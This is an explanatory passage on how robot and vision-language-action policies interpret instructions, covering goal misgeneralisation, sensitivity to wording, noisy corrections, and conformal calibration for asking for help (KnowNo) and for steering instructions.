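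In one experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. The reward was correct throughout training, but "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" had always earned the same amount, so the training gave no evidence of which one the designers meant.

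Position can cause the same problem. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, skilfully avoiding obstacles. An agent can also learn to pursue an intermediate step. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

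None of these agents received instructions. Adding "get the coin" to every level might not have helped, for the same reason that a VLA can ignore its instructions if each training scene has only one task. The instruction helps only if some training tasks require different actions under the two interpretations.

Even a few such cases can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This won't always be so easy, partly because the researchers already knew which coincidence to break. In a maze game, an agent looking for cheese kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the researchers spread it over quite a large area. Another approach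 is to let the agent keep learning on the changed levels without rewards, which *CoinRun* (2023) reports can produce the right goal in the coin game.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder for a robot's supervisor to notice than jerky, random movement, because an arm that smoothly carries the wrong medicine to the bedside looks as if it is working.

### Different words for the same task

So far, the words have meant the same thing in training and in use, apart from "up". But users also choose words that the robot's developers didn't.

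*Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) tested how much varied wording in training helps. The study used four simulated environments, including a household text game and two Meta-World robot-arm tasks. At each step, a program compared the agent's action with an expert's and produced two remarks, one about the last action ("You seem to be heading away from the right route") and one about the next. One group of agents trained on remarks from fixed templates, and another on versions that GPT-4 had reworded. In testing, GPT-4 stood in for a human teacher, choosing when to comment and how to word its remarks.

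Agents trained without language scored 37.95% on average. Training with templates raised this to 47.81%, and varied wording raised it to 57.95%. The first increase isn't surprising, because the remarks often contained the expert's next action. The second is more informative, because both groups received the same information in training and differed only in how it was worded. Agents that had seen only one phrasing of each remark were less prepared for a teacher who phrased things freely. But GPT-4 wrote both the varied training sentences and the test feedback, so the agents trained on varied wording may have benefited from familiarity with its style and could find people harder to understand.

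*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of test tasks that randomly paraphrases instructions and feedback, so that a developer can't get a good score by tuning an agent to one set of sentences.

Large robot models are still sensitive to wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), Watts and Cui looked for small changes to an instruction that had large effects on π0 and π0.5 in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of attempts when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another case, changing "plate" to "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. π0 put an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of attempts when the instruction included the word "purple" and 8% when it didn't. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success rate by 44 percentage points.

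These are the most striking results of a deliberate search, and Watts and Cui didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but not a 98-point gap over 50 attempts per phrase. The π0 model had already trained on rephrased instructions, which improved its success on naturally worded requests by a relative 20%. Varied wording therefore helps, as Xi and colleagues found, but doesn't solve the problem.

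Convoluted instructions reduced π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47% on tasks it was fine-tuned on. On other tasks, its success rate was about 50% whether the instructions were standard, natural or convoluted. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to. If so, its steady performance on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show that it understands the instructions, and is consistent with evidence that VLAs can succeed without using them.

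Watts and Cui also looked for the best wording of each task. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks with unfamiliar object names than on the others. With the best wording they found, the gap was only 3 points. The best wording also raised π0.5's success on tasks outside its fine-tuning from 52% to 66%. A failure on a new task therefore doesn't prove that the policy lacks the skill, because the user's words may have failed to select it. In terms of the Bayesian account, the right task has some prior weight, but the policy treats the instruction as evidence for a different task.

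A user can't try dozens of phrasings, so Watts and Cui had a language model analyze how π0 responded to thousands of them. The model then wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of changing it to "dish". Another model rewrites each instruction according to these rules before the robot starts. For one test, Watts and Cui showed people videos of the tasks and collected 363 different phrases by asking how they would request each task from a child, an adult and a robot. The rules raised success on these phrases by 20% to 25%, depending on which model did the rewriting.

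Those are relative gains from a low base. π0 succeeded on only 23% of attempts with people's own words, and the rules raised this to about 28% or 29%. Part of the gain came from rewriting itself, because a model that rewrote instructions without the rules also improved success. On π0.5, the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its fine-tuning and made no difference on other tasks. Rewriting can remove words that confuse a policy but can't teach it a skill it lacks.

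### Corrections that are wrong, vague or contradictory

A person correcting a robot may confuse left and right, misjudge a distance or change their mind. How the policy should respond to a correction depends on how often its teacher is likely to be wrong, which it learns from the corrections in its training.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of six rooms, and the teacher names the wrong room 10% of the time, with each of the other five equally likely. The object is in the red room, but the teacher first says "green". An ideal policy now gives the green room a 90% chance and the red room 2%. The teacher then says "red", which brings both to 48%. If the teacher says "red" again, the red room's chance rises to 98%, so recovering from one mistake takes about two more corrections.

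If the teacher was never wrong during training, "green" rules out every other room, and a later "red" rules out the green one. Every task then has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. A real network will still do something, but its training hasn't determined what. GPL's correction program never named a wrong room, so GPL had no chance to learn to recover from a teacher's mistake. Developers could add errors to the training corrections, ideally about as often as users make them.

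A vague correction is less dangerous. A user is almost equally likely to say "Not like that" whatever they want, so an ideal policy's beliefs barely change and the robot wastes another attempt.

Xi and colleagues deliberately gave faulty feedback at every step to an agent trained with varied wording. The remarks were redundant, irrelevant or misleading, such as by naming the wrong action or object. The agent did about as well as one trained without any language. Xi and colleagues conclude that it can withstand misleading information, which is useful if a user is unreliable.

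The result is only partly reassuring, because the bad remarks wiped out an advantage that had averaged 20 points with good ones. The test also mixed harmless remarks with misleading ones, so a teacher who always gave plausible but wrong directions might do more damage. Resistance to bad advice is only valuable in a system that uses good advice. The VLAs that Park and colleagues tested recovered from about as many failures with reversed corrections as with correct ones, mainly because they made little use of either. Xi and colleagues' agents did use good advice, and their scores rose as they received it more often.

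### Asking when more than one action is plausible

When an instruction is ambiguous, a question may cost the user less than a failed attempt. But a robot that asks before every action is tiresome, and a language model can be very confident in a wrong answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a system called KnowNo that decides when to ask. In their example, a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The system works as follows:

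1. A language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

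The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. The developers first collect N example scenarios and label the correct option in each. For every scenario they calculate

κ = 1 − (score of the correct option),

which is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the values of κ from lowest to highest. The value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, is q̂. The threshold for keeping an option is then 1 − q̂.

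With N = 19 and ε = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is the 18th lowest of the 19 values. If that value is 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, only that option can remain and the robot acts.

The correct option is in the set whenever the new scenario's κ is no higher than q̂. If the scenario comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its κ is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 possible positions among them, so it has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being no higher than q̂. This 90% chance holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor scores lead to larger sets and more questions.

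If a task had ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the whole sequence would succeed only 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each complete sequence as one example and use the lowest score among its correct steps. The resulting threshold applies to every step and gives the promised rate for the whole sequence.

The KnowNo experiments used 400 calibration scenarios and a slightly stricter threshold to allow for an unlucky sample. Across these experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. The reduction matters because a robot could meet any target by asking all the time.

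The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration ones, the user answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. Picking the right bowl but dropping it still counts as a failure. The success rate is also an average over all scenarios, so the robot could do much worse than 90% in cluttered kitchens if it did better in tidy ones.

The first condition is the hardest to meet for an unfamiliar task. In the stacking example, a policy might assign such high confidence to "behind" that no other option reached the threshold. It would then act without asking, and calibration on the three familiar positions wouldn't reveal the problem. Option E helps only if the model detects that its list is incomplete.

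### Leaving the original instruction alone

Calibration can also be used to decide whether to change an instruction. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a small vision-language model to steer a VLA with sentences, without changing the VLA's weights. Every few steps, the steering model uses the camera images to replace the user's instruction with a more immediate one.

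To train the steering model, the researchers used one model to describe videos of the robot at work and another to write 16 variations of each series of descriptions. They tested these on the VLA and kept the ones that produced the most successes. The system therefore learned which sentences work from the results, without assuming that the VLA understands them as a person would. In one demonstration, the robot put a green cube in a bin and a person took it out. With the original instruction, the VLA then put the cube in the wrong bin. With the steering model's instruction to put the cube in the blue bin, the VLA put it there.

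But steering sometimes makes a VLA worse, especially in scenes unlike those used for training. Jeong and colleagues measure its effect as

Δ = (success rate with steering) − (success rate with the original instruction).

They trained a small network, the *improvement head*, to predict Δ from the first camera images and the instruction. This prediction may be wrong, so steering whenever it is at least zero could do harm. To set a threshold, they collected new test scenes in which steering had lowered the success rate, and sorted the predictions for these m harmful cases from lowest to highest. The threshold is the prediction in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the largest acceptable rate of harmful steering. The system steers only if a new prediction reaches this threshold, and otherwise uses the original instruction.

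The rank argument is the same as in KnowNo. A new harmful case has at most a probability α of scoring above nearly all the earlier ones, so the system wrongly steers in no more than that share of harmful cases. These are the results with α = 10%:

| | Steered when harmful | Steered when helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, steering if predicted Δ ≥ 0 | 38.9% | 70.2% |
| Simulation, calibrated threshold | 9.3% | 67.8% |
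| Real robot, steering if predicted Δ ≥ 0 | 61.1% | 100% |
| Real robot, calibrated threshold | 2.2% | 99.6% |

Calibration prevented most of the harmful steering with little loss of helpful steering, but it had only a small effect on overall success. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 70.9% of attempts when the system always steered, 75.0% when it steered on a positive prediction, and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold. Over 10,000 attempts, the gain from steering only on a positive prediction is clear, but the further gain from calibration could be due to chance.

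The real-robot figures also cover only four training tasks and variations on them. Judging by the refusal rates, about a quarter of the attempts were harmful cases, and the researchers say calibration reduced the harm on one task in particular, putting a bowl on a microwave and closing its door. The improvement head may largely have learned to recognise that task. That would be useful in a workplace with a fixed set of jobs, but it would make the results weaker evidence that the system can generally tell when steering will hurt.

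The simulated tests give better evidence about new tasks. Jeong and colleagues made up 13 new combinations of familiar objects and actions, such as putting a wine bottle in a drawer when the training task had used a bowl. Steering improved success on these combinations, while fine-tuning the VLA directly on the same successful attempts slightly reduced it. The VLA already had the skills, and the right sentences got it to use them. Sentences can't supply a skill the VLA lacks, so they won't get a robot trained only to pick and place objects to pour from a cup.

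"Harmful" in this work means that a sentence lowers the success rate, not that it is dangerous, and a robot that falls back on the original instruction can still break something. Jeong and colleagues tested sentences from their own steering model, not corrections from users. The same calculation could be used to decide whether to pass a person's correction on to a VLA. This would be worthwhile because corrections often did worse than a plain retry in Park and colleagues' tests, but it would first require collecting enough examples of harmful corrections.

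As with KnowNo, the guarantee applies only to scenes like those used for calibration. Jeong and colleagues collected 20 calibration attempts for every combination of changes to the scene and the instruction. A robot that moves to another building, or gets a user who phrases instructions differently, may need a new calibration set, and neither system has a built-in way to detect when the old set no longer applies.
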